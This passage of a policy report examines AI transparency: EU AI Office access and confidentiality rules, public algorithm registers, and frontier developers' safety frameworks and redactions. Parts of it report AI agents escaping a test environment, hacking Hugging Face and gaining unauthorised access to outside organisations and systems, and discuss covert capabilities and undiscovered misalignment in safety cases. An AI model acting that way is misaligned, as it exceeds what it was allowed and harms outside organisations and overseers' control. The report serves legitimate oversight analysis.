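Meta refused to sign the Code, complaining that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. TechInformed noted that no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A September 2026 European Commission list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but still omits Meta and major Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

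xAI's partial signature means that it must give the AI Office nearly unredacted Model Reports even as it argues in California that high-level facts about its training data are too valuable to publish. The two positions are compatible, since the AI Office must keep the reports confidential.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers that did not sign the Code of Practice must show by other means that they comply with the Act. If Meta, which did not sign, offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, the AI Office can still demand the documentation in Annex XI, including the evaluation results. But Meta has not promised to publish a summary or to deliver a full report at launch, so the AI Office has to know when to ask for documentation from Meta and other developers that did not sign.

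### Access to weights and source code

Documents are of limited use if the developer's tests were poor or its account is untrue. Article 92 of the Act therefore lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules.

The Commission must first adopt a decision specifying the access it wants and the deadline. It may ask to use the model through an application programming interface (API), the usual way for software to send questions to a model. It may also demand the source code, the model's weights, or access to the computers that run it. The regulation allows inspectors to examine and change the system's state while they interact with the model, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The access must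 be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, but the developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede it.

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the inspectors do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the inspectors' questions might work out which dangers they were testing for and adjust the model before the next round. The Illinois law, in contrast, lets the developer restrict its auditor's note-taking and copying.

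Outside experts must promise to keep the information confidential, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them. The EU treaties' general duty of professional secrecy also applies to them. To judge their independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can submit reasoned objections to an expert but has no veto. If an expert fails to protect confidential information, the Commission may end the appointment.

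The July amendments gave the AI Office another way to get information about AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. When the same company develops both the model and the system, the Office usually supervises the system as well. It can then inspect the company's premises in the EU, copy its records and question its staff. This could help the Office find facts that are in internal messages or server logs rather than in a report.

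### Confidentiality rings

Once the Commission suspects a violation, it may have to show one company evidence that belongs to another. Suppose a software business complains that a developer concealed a dangerous flaw, and submits its own source code and customer records as evidence. The Commission investigates and sends the developer preliminary findings, which could lead to a fine. The developer has a right to defend itself, but it may also compete with the business that complained.

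Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 resolves this with a confidentiality ring, a group of outsiders who may read secret documents but not pass them on, even to the developer. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets redacted. Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the full file. The developer engages them, and the Commission must receive their names in advance. They may not be the developer's employees or use the secret documents for any unrelated purpose. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents at its own offices.

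If a member of the ring takes a job with the developer or one of its competitors within three years after the investigation ends, both the member and the developer must inform the Commission. The member must also give an assurance that they no longer have access to the documents. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the ring if the likely harm to the document's owner outweighs the document's importance for the defence.

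The regulation also lets the Commission test claims of secrecy in these proceedings. It may set a deadline for a company to justify its claim for each document or passage, and to supply a redacted version with a short description of each piece it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. The Commission may also decide to disclose information that it doesn't consider secret, or that an overriding interest requires it to disclose. The company then has a week to object, after which the Commission must issue a reasoned decision before disclosing the information.

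These rules apply to proceedings that could end in a fine, and they mainly serve the company under investigation. Researchers and journalists cannot join the confidentiality ring. A developer also does not have to justify what it removes from its ordinary public summary under the Code, although a check there might help readers most.

### The first uses of the new powers

The AI Office's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions, according to Mätzler (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

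Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent humans or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but said some developers had not needed a request because they were already in close dialogue with the Commission. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another and then impose a fine.

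In October, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, said that both companies had received requests after the AI Office judged their voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. The requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Both companies had signed the Code, so their cases suggest that even signatories' voluntary disclosures can leave the AI Office without answers it needs.

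Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier also said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the only enforcement steps reported by early December were requests for information. There were no reports that the Commission had demanded a model's weights, ordered a developer to disable its logging or imposed a fine. It is therefore too early to tell whether developers will comply with the most intrusive powers or challenge them in court.

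### Can outsiders request a Model Report?

The EU's general access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, lets EU citizens and residents request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest.

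Article 78 does not expressly exempt Model Reports from the EU's law on public access to documents, whereas SB 53 exempts the summaries that developers send to California from the state's public records law. A European researcher could therefore request a Model Report and argue that the public needs to know how close a model came to a dangerous threshold. The Commission would probably reply that Article 78 and the exception for commercial interests protect most of the report. It could also withhold details that would help an attacker, since the EU's access law protects public security too.

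It is still unclear whether such a request could succeed. The researcher may have the best chance of getting partial access, such as to a test score without the method behind it. Even a refusal could be useful, because the researcher could challenge it in the EU courts and get a ruling on how far Article 78 extends.

### The redacted biological test under EU law

The developer with the new virus test would have to disclose far more in the EU than in the United States. Its model scored 62, below the threshold of 70, and its American transparency report omits both the method and the score. If the developer has also signed the Code, the test belongs in its Model Report, because biological weapons are among the risks that every signatory must assess.

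By the time the model goes on the European market, or shortly after if the developer uses the grace period, the AI Office should have the score, the tasks, the scoring method and at least five samples of the model's answers. The developer can't withhold the method as a trade secret, or the score on the grounds that it might attract malicious users. The AI Office also has the unredacted framework, so it can check that 62 is below the threshold.

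A company that builds laboratory software on the model would probably learn only that the model has some biological knowledge and refuses certain requests. Annex XII doesn't list evaluation results, and the developer could cite trade secrecy if the customer asked how the test worked. The public summary might say that the biological risk was acceptable but omit the method, the score and any sign that something was missing. European readers would learn more from the developer's American report, where the redactions at least show that a method and a score exist.

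If the developer had not signed the Code, the AI Office could still obtain the test and its result under Annex XI, but it would have to request them. The Act would not require the developer to publish anything about the test.

The AI Office is also better placed than the American states to catch a lie. If the model had really scored 74, the random samples might look too capable for the reported score, and the Office could ask for more. The Commission could then get access to the model and repeat the test with the developer's logging switched off. A biologist appointed by the Commission might also notice that the test omits the hardest step in growing the virus, a flaw the Illinois auditor isn't asked to look for.

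All of this depends on someone at the AI Office reading the report closely and knowing enough to question it. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether anyone had done so, because Article 78 protects the report and the developer's answers to any questions about it.

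## Algorithm registers: what the public entries leave out

Most algorithm registers are meant to inform the public, unlike the confidential reports that developers send to the AI Office. A government body that uses an algorithm fills in a standard form, and its answers appear on an official website. Because every entry has the same fields, readers can compare agencies and notice when one has left something out. The entries still omit a great deal, and trade secrecy seems to explain only a small part of what is missing.

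### How an entry can hide a fact

Suppose a city buys a tool that scores benefit claims for likely fraud, and the register has a field for the data the tool uses. The city could leave the field blank, which shows readers that something is missing but not why. It could write "information about the applicant", which fills the field but hides that the tool uses postcodes. Some registers have a sealed section where the city could give the full answer only to officials. The city could also file no entry, in which case the public might never learn that the tool exists.

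A register may also have no field for the fact in question. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) calls this a structural omission. It uses the term reporting omission for cases where the field exists but the agency left it empty. Whoever designed the form is at fault for a structural omission, and only the agency is at fault for a reporting omission.

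### The Dutch register

The Netherlands launched its national algorithm register in December 2022, and participation is voluntary. According to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026), the register's publication standard has sections for general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. The standard has no separate field for training data. Agencies describe their data in free text, so an agency could complete the whole form without disclosing what data its system was trained on.

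An agency that doesn't want to register an algorithm can leave it out without claiming an exemption. Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. Only 5 percent of the entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The register has since become one of the largest in the world, and Das and Guha counted 1,507 records in the summer of 2026.

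A fairly full entry can still leave readers unaware of how a system might fail. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs et al., 2026) studied one Dutch city's entry for Avola, a contractor-built tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The entry covered the datasets, the laws that Avola applies, the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure. The researchers then asked eight people from the city government, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map the whole system. The maps helped the researchers identify hazards they could not have found from the register alone, such as deteriorating performance and applicants being unable to contest a wrongful decision. The entry listed the parts of the system but did not show how they worked together, and these gaps had little to do with trade secrets.

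### The UK's transparency standard

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) has been mandatory for central government since February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly, once the tool reaches the pilot stage. Each record has two public tiers, a short one for general readers and a longer one that covers matters such as the tool's design, data and risks.

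A department decides what to withhold by imagining a freedom-of-information request for the complete record. It may leave out whatever it could lawfully refuse to release. If it would refuse to confirm that the tool exists, it should not publish any record, although the policy expects such cases to be rare.

In most other cases, the policy recommends a less detailed answer, such as the general type of data instead of the specific sources. A department can instead mark a field "EXEMPT" and add a reason, such as national security. This label is more useful to readers because it shows that something is missing and why. But the policy reserves it mainly for fields that are completely exempt, or for departments that want to explain why a record is thin. A department that doesn't want to draw attention to a gap can therefore comply by giving a vague answer.

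Nobody outside a department has to approve its exemptions, and departments face no penalty for failing to file. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* also lets departments meet their commitment by showing how they plan to publish a record. The Department for Work and Pensions used such a plan to refuse a request for information about AI tools it intended to register, arguing that it would publish the information later. The UK's information regulator, the ICO, rejected this argument in September 2025 in *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*.

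In 2023 a requester asked another department, the tax authority HMRC, how it used large language models when checking claims for research tax credits. HMRC refused to confirm or deny that it held any information. The Information Commissioner accepted the refusal in November 2024, but the requester appealed to the First-tier Tribunal and won (*Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner*, 2025).

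### China's filing system

China's system covers companies rather than government agencies, and regulators are its main audience. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that in practice the system applies to all public-facing AI services. A company that doesn't file may be unable to launch its service or may have to take it down.

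The company must send the Cyberspace Administration of China a security self-assessment, using a template for its type of algorithm. Providers of large models must also submit their rules for labelling data, lists of blocked keywords and the test sets they use for evaluation. These providers often go through several rounds of consultation and testing with local officials.

The public sees only the algorithm's name, category and main purpose, the company, the product and a filing number. The regulator releases these details in batches of Word documents, with no searchable website. By November 2025 there were 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, and about two-thirds of the entries were for generative AI services. A company doesn't have to claim that its test results are secret, because the public entry has no field for them. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify the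 detailed submissions they receive from companies.

### The EU database and its restricted section

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as some recruitment tools, to register them in an EU database. Public authorities that use these systems must register too. Most of the database is public, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

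Under Article 49(4), the restricted entries also omit the brief description of a system's data and operating logic that developers must normally provide. Because access is restricted, a journalist can't use the database to find out whether a border agency scores asylum applicants with AI. Officials who look up the system won't learn from its entry how the scoring works. They can request the full technical documentation, but only if they know which system to ask about. These restrictions depend on the area in which the system is used, so they apply even when neither the developer nor the agency has anything sensitive to protect.

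The EU's 2026 simplification package delays the rules behind this database, which cover high-risk systems in sensitive areas, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The European Commission also proposed lighter registration for systems that operate in a high-risk area but perform a task that is not itself high-risk. A program that only reformats job applications might be an example. The change would matter because developers make this judgement about their own systems, and a public entry lets outsiders dispute it.

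| | Netherlands | UK | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who files** | Government bodies | Central government bodies | Companies with public-facing services | Developers of high-risk systems; public authorities that use them |
| **Is filing compulsory?** | No | Yes, but without penalties | Yes, or the service may be blocked | Yes, once the delayed rules apply |
| **What the public can read** | Purpose, data, functioning and responsible use | Both tiers of the record | A few basic facts | Basic description, except in restricted areas |
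| **What only officials can read** | No sealed section | No sealed section | Self-assessments and technical details | Entries on policing, migration, asylum and borders |
| **Easiest way to leave out a fact** | File no entry | Give a vague answer | No public field for it | Restricted section |

### Neglect, security and trade secrets

The largest count so far suggests that many of the gaps come from the design of the forms. Das and Guha compared 8,368 records from 17 national and international registers, using 23 fields that a register might include. Every register named the system and the organisation responsible, but only the Dutch and US registers had a field for risks. Only the French and US registers covered outside evaluations, and only the US register had a field for how people could appeal.

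Registers with more fields were not necessarily more informative. The US federal inventory had 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies had completed only 55 percent of them. Argentina's records were complete, but its register had just five fields. UK departments filled in nearly every field, but this may be a poor measure of how much they disclosed, because the broad descriptions that UK policy encourages count as completed fields just as precise answers do.

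Missing entries are harder to count. Das and Guha compared the national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European collection of government AI projects. They could match only nine of the collection's 168 Dutch systems, and six of its 135 UK systems, to the national registers. These figures suggest that neither the registers nor the collection is close to complete. They don't prove that the unmatched systems were missing from the registers, because some may have been registered under different names and the collection includes many pilots. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, a UK minister acknowledged that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in operation across departments.

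Neglect probably explains many of the missing UK records. Computer Weekly reports that the register held seven records in March 2024, when eight of 32 public bodies in a survey said they always or usually complied with the standard. A year later, the Public Accounts Committee complained in *Use of AI in government* (2025) that progress was slow and too few departments were reporting. By the summer of 2026 there were 133 records. Trade secrets are unlikely to have become less valuable over those two years, so the growth suggests that departments had neglected to file many of the earlier records.

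Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency have not met even the minimal standards the Trump administration set for disclosing their use of AI.

Security accounts for other omissions, often in areas where mistakes can do the most harm. The EU's restricted section is the clearest example. In the UK, police forces are outside the mandate because they are operationally independent of the government, and DSIT's *Response* to an information request shows that they had submitted only two records. Security arguments can also be overused. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) guidance points out that obscurity is a weak defence against cyber attacks, and that a tool put at risk by the information in its record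 probably has flaws that need fixing anyway.

There is no count of how many fields agencies left blank because of trade secrets. Agencies rarely say why they left a field blank, and vague answers don't look like omissions. Trade secrecy would seldom justify leaving out a whole entry, since a tool's purpose and the agency using it are rarely commercially valuable secrets. It is more likely to affect details such as how a tool weighs its inputs, which most registers hardly cover.

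### The BOSCO case

The Spanish government uses software called BOSCO to decide who receives a discount on their electricity bill because of low income or other hardship. Civio, a transparency group, found that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount, and asked the responsible ministry for the source code to find out why.

Spain's transparency council refused to order the release of the code. It cited intellectual property and the protection of personal data, according to FSFE (2026), a European free-software group. Civio did get some documents, which it lists in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*. They include a functional analysis of BOSCO and a set of use cases. Documents like these describe what a program is supposed to do, but a programmer may have made a mistake turning the rules into code, as Civio suspected.

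Civio went to court and lost twice. In 2024 the National Court relied on a government security report, described in Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024). According to the report, someone who knew the code could attack the ministry's systems, use them to mine cryptocurrency and even reach the tax agency's data. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) describes the group's appeal. Civio objected that the government had not raised these dangers before the transparency council, and argued that the government had a legal duty to consider releasing part of the code with the sensitive passages removed.

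The Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025 in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) and ordered the government to release the code. According to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the main principle is that the government can't treat national security or intellectual property as automatic grounds for secrecy when an algorithm affects people's rights, and has to justify secrecy in the particular case.

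Civio published an English translation of the judgment that November. A report from Madrid's city government (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2025) treats the ruling as especially relevant to requests for source code. But the case took seven years, and most people who are refused a discount on their electricity bill could not litigate for that long. The ministry also owned BOSCO, so the court did not have to decide what the government should do when a private company owns the code and says that publication would help its competitors.

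### When the secret belongs to a supplier

Many public bodies buy their algorithms, and suppliers' secrecy can limit what those bodies disclose. A city that bought a fraud-scoring tool may want to publish the factors behind a score but have signed a contract that forbids it. It may not even know the factors, in which case it can only publish a vague register entry.

UK policy aims to prevent this before the contract is signed. Departments should state in their invitations to tender that they will publish a record, and companies that want to sell tools for decisions about the public "should be comfortable with this level of transparency". This is sensible, because a department has the most bargaining power while companies are still competing for its business. For existing contracts, the guidance suggests explaining to a reluctant supplier that the fields require only a general picture of the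 tool, but it doesn't give departments power to compel an answer. If the supplier still refuses, the department can use a commercial exemption, though the policy warns against applying it too broadly.

A public body may also find its supplier's secrecy convenient. If the fraud tool wrongly flags far more disabled claimants than others, both the city and the company have reasons to keep that quiet, and the company's trade secrets give them a respectable excuse. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that decision-makers' secrecy claims should therefore not be accepted at face value. It proposes starting with a tool's error rates and how they differ between groups, which an agency can publish without revealing how the tool works. Large disparities would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, and the decision-maker would have to justify keeping the rest secret.

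This approach would work well for the fraud tool. A competitor could not rebuild the tool from the fact that 12 percent of its accusations were wrong, but a claimant's lawyer would find that figure very useful. The agency can often calculate the rate itself by checking how many flagged claims turned out to be honest, without needing the supplier's permission to look inside the tool.

### What registers can offer for frontier models

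Registers describe particular uses of a system, while the main safety questions about a frontier model concern what it can do, whoever uses it. Suppose a UK health agency builds an appointment chatbot on the model that scored 62 on its developer's virus test. The agency's ATRS record should explain what the chatbot does, who is responsible for it and how staff handle its mistakes. The agency would have no reason to mention the virus test and probably wouldn't know the score, so complete records of this kind, however many there were, would not show whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

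China's filing system comes closer because its large-model track examines the model itself. But it focuses largely on harmful content and national security, and the regulator keeps the test materials, so the system resembles the EU's confidential Model Reports more than a public register.

Some features of registers would still be useful for frontier models. A standard form with a field for each major danger would make it obvious when a US developer had left a test result out of its summary. If the developer had to write "EXEMPT" and a reason in the empty field, readers could also tell whether it was citing trade secrets or security. Forbidding vague answers would be important, because they have weakened the UK's register even though nearly all its fields are filled in.

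Missing entries should also be easier to spot for frontier models than for government algorithms. Governments use so many algorithms that the UK has no complete list of the ones it uses, but there are few large frontier developers, and New York already requires them to register. An official could check each company's new models against the published entries in an afternoon.

Registers of government algorithms could be more useful if their entries named the underlying model and linked to its system card. A reader who learned of a serious flaw in a model could then find out which public services depended on it. Peljto and colleagues point out that neither the Dutch standard nor the Eurocities network's standard has a field for attaching such a document.

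## Company safety frameworks and evaluation results

AI companies largely design their own safety disclosures, whereas a government designs the form for an algorithm register. The companies choose the tests, set the score at which a result becomes worrying, decide how much detail to give and remove what they want to keep secret. Redactions account for only part of what readers miss, because a company can also change a threshold or describe a result vaguely, and it may not have to publish anything about a model it never releases.

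### How a threshold can move

The number of companies with frontier AI frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. But the law mostly lists topics to cover and lets each company decide which results would be alarming.

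Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to develop them. Since May 2026 it has covered only models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, so a model that met the old threshold could fall below the new one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, in its August risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may significantly help people trying to develop such weapons but concludes that the models don't meet the new threshold.

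Anthropic (2026) lists the change in a public change log and says that the new wording tracks the danger better. That may be right, since a company writing a threshold years in advance can easily choose the wrong measure. But the commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it without seeming dangerous, and argues that they should need much stronger reasons to do so. A reader who learns only that a model is "below the threshold" has to find out which version of the threshold the company means.

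OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules. After an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, the company said in August 2026 that the rules were out of date and paused a major training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### What the companies promise to disclose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework, promises a "Risk Report" every three to six months. The report must cover every model the company has released and some that only its staff use. It gives test results, describes the safeguards and explains why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic may redact it to comply with the law, to protect public safety or privacy, or to protect "trade secrets, or other confidential business information". The policy lists these reasons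 only as examples, so it permits redaction for more reasons than SB 53 does. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, but warns that many justifications will be "very high-level".

Anthropic's employees see more of the final report than the public does. At least 200 of them receive it without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a lightly redacted version. Employees can also report violations of the policy anonymously. This is a useful check because an employee who has read the full text can tell whether the public version is misleading. However, it relies on people challenging their own employer.

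Outside reviewers can also see nearly everything if Anthropic commissions a full external review. The policy requires one only when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, probably because of automation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a very high bar. Anthropic could therefore heavily redact a report on a less capable model without having to commission a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, can request a review of any report, but it had not done so when the August report came out.

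The policy's rules on publication and review don't commit Anthropic to giving any government an unredacted Risk Report. The AI Office should still receive much of the same material, because Anthropic signed the EU Code of Practice.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities. For major deployments, the company promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarise them to protect safety or intellectual property. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight.

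Google DeepMind's promise to inform governments about dangerous models is subject to the proviso about proprietary information quoted earlier, so the company could warn a government that a model had reached a dangerous level while withholding the evidence. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI could redact its publications to protect public safety, national security or intellectual property, and might give unredacted versions to government agencies or qualified outside testers. That wording commits xAI to very little, but it has since accepted a firm duty to the AI Office by signing the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so the AI Office has to ask Meta for its results.

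The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranks Anthropic first overall, partly for relatively strong transparency. OpenAI leads on risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. The grades cover much more than disclosure, so they don't show which company withholds the most.

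The most generous disclosure promises may also be the hardest to enforce. Anthropic says it did not design its policy to meet every legal duty, and that it handles SB 53 in a separate document. California can penalise a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under SB 53, but it is less clear whether the state can penalise a developer for breaking a promise made elsewhere, such as Anthropic's commitment to disclose every redaction.

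### What Anthropic redacted in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that it received a version containing five passages that are missing from the public one. Anthropic says it redacted text from the report that would either "directly increase misuse-related risk" or reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit".

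The second reason is stricter than SB 53's trade-secret ground, because Anthropic has to weigh its commercial interest against the public's interest in knowing. But Anthropic does the weighing itself, and readers can't tell from this general statement which reason applies to which passage. The company used almost the same words in a 2025 pilot report. Its April 2026 update on its model Claude Mythos Preview omits the word "directly". This may have been only a stylistic edit, but it leaves more room to redact text that would help an attacker only indirectly.

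Anthropic's first full Risk Report, also from February, omits an entire appendix. The contents page lists item 7.7 only as "[Appendix redacted]", without its title. The next appendix starts on the same page, so readers can't tell how long the redacted one was.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of their importance, because five redacted passages might contain suppliers' names or the main evidence for a conclusion. Anthropic's policy has a better test, which is whether a reader of the public version could still "meaningfully assess" the company's conclusions. However, Anthropic's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, its board and the Trust decide whether a report fails this test.

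The August 2026 report, which thezvi puts at 186 pages, has a section on the scope of its redactions. As an unusual check, Anthropic also gave its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal documents, staff messages and code, and asked whether the report's draft section on misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer didn't intend) misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web, the model's review called the draft candid and largely faithful, but criticised Anthropic for fully redacting one incident, which was among the most informative about the model's alignment. The review argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version.

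Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but kept the incident secret. Readers now know that an important incident is missing, which they might not have understood from the redaction alone. They should still be careful about relying on the review, because Anthropic trained the reviewer and chose what it could see, and the whole exercise took 24 minutes.

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed several embarrassing facts it could probably have withheld, including a long failure of its biological safeguards. This makes it less likely that the company redacts whatever looks bad. thezvi was moderately reassured, but only on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders cannot test that assumption with the public version.

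### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the conclusion into claims and gives evidence for each one. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) works this way, with eight main claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do a lot of harm without their reasoning or actions revealing it. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not discovered.

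A safety case makes missing evidence easier to spot than an ordinary system card does, because a claim looks weak if nothing supports it. A system card can report many test results without showing that the company left others out. For example, the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview records even the correction of two typos, but it only helps readers track changes to what Anthropic published, not find what the company never included.

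The evidence in a safety case can still be secret. Anthropic argues against undiscovered misalignment in its models partly on the grounds that the way it trained them probably didn't cause any. To judge this claim, an outsider would need to know the training methods, which the policy lets the company redact. thezvi found the claims about training especially hard to evaluate from outside.

METR's reviews suggest that access to the evidence can change a reader's view. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. After seeing the private August report and extensive internal data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

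OpenAI described its use of safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. These reviews could improve the company's decisions even if nobody outside sees the documents. For disclosure, it matters most whether OpenAI publishes the evidence along with the argument. If it said only that a model passed its safety case, readers would learn little more than if it said the model stayed below a threshold.

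### Which evaluation results are missing

Companies publish some raw scores. Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff use. On a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. On Anthropic's general index of ability, Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead, with wide error bars. If Anthropic had published only the index, Model 2 would have looked like a small improvement over Mythos 5. A company can therefore create quite different impressions by choosing which scores to report, without redacting anything.

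Scores also mean little without the test questions and conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Even members of Congress can struggle to get these details. After the events at OpenAI, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that Anthropic did not fully explain which models and types of test the review covered, or what instructions it had given the models.

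A low score may also mean that the tester didn't draw out the model's full ability. Evaluators try to do this with elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques. An internal report had already recorded the problem, and the company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. A member of the public who saw only the scores could not have known that stronger techniques might raise them.

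Evaluation results from before a company adds safeguards matter because safeguards can fail. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced some 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors that hired them screened them too loosely to keep out even relatively unskilled attackers. Anthropic later found no clearly concerning misuse. But the relevant safety result for those contractors was what the models could do without the filters. A system card that reported only how often the finished product refused dangerous requests would have greatly understated the risk.

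Internal disagreement rarely reaches the public either. In August Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The review by Mythos 5 disclosed that this decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anthropic's policy requires the company to send internal feedback on a Risk Report to its board and the Trust, but not to publish it. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can reject its advice. If they did so before a launch, outsiders would learn more from the group's reasons than from additional test scores.

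### Telling a security redaction from a commercial one

Companies have a good reason to resist full publication, especially for biological and cyber risks, because publishing test material could cause the harm the test was meant to prevent. The questions in a biological test may describe the steps that amateurs usually get wrong, and the model's best answers may explain how to get them right. A cyber evaluation might list unpatched flaws in widely used software.

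This argument justifies withholding the dangerous details but seldom the overall result. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's project to find software flaws discovered 10,000 critical ones in a month. The public can learn a lot from that number about what the company's models can do, and an attacker can't use it to break into anything.

Asking what a malicious reader, and then a competitor, could do with a redacted passage helps reveal the real reason for the redaction. The answers can differ within a single evaluation, such as the developer's virus test from the earlier sections, on which its model scored 62 against a threshold of 70.

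| Part of the virus test | Would it help an attacker? | Would it help a competitor? | What the company could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 62 | Very little | Very little | The score and the threshold |
| Questions and answers | Yes, if they explain difficult steps | Yes, by saving the cost of writing a test | Topics covered and who wrote the questions |
| Elicitation technique | Yes, if it also gets past the filters | Often | How long specialists spent and how much the score rose |
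| Score without safeguards | Very little | Very little | The score, next to the one with safeguards |
| Staff objections to the conclusion | Rarely | Rarely | The point in dispute and how the company decided it |

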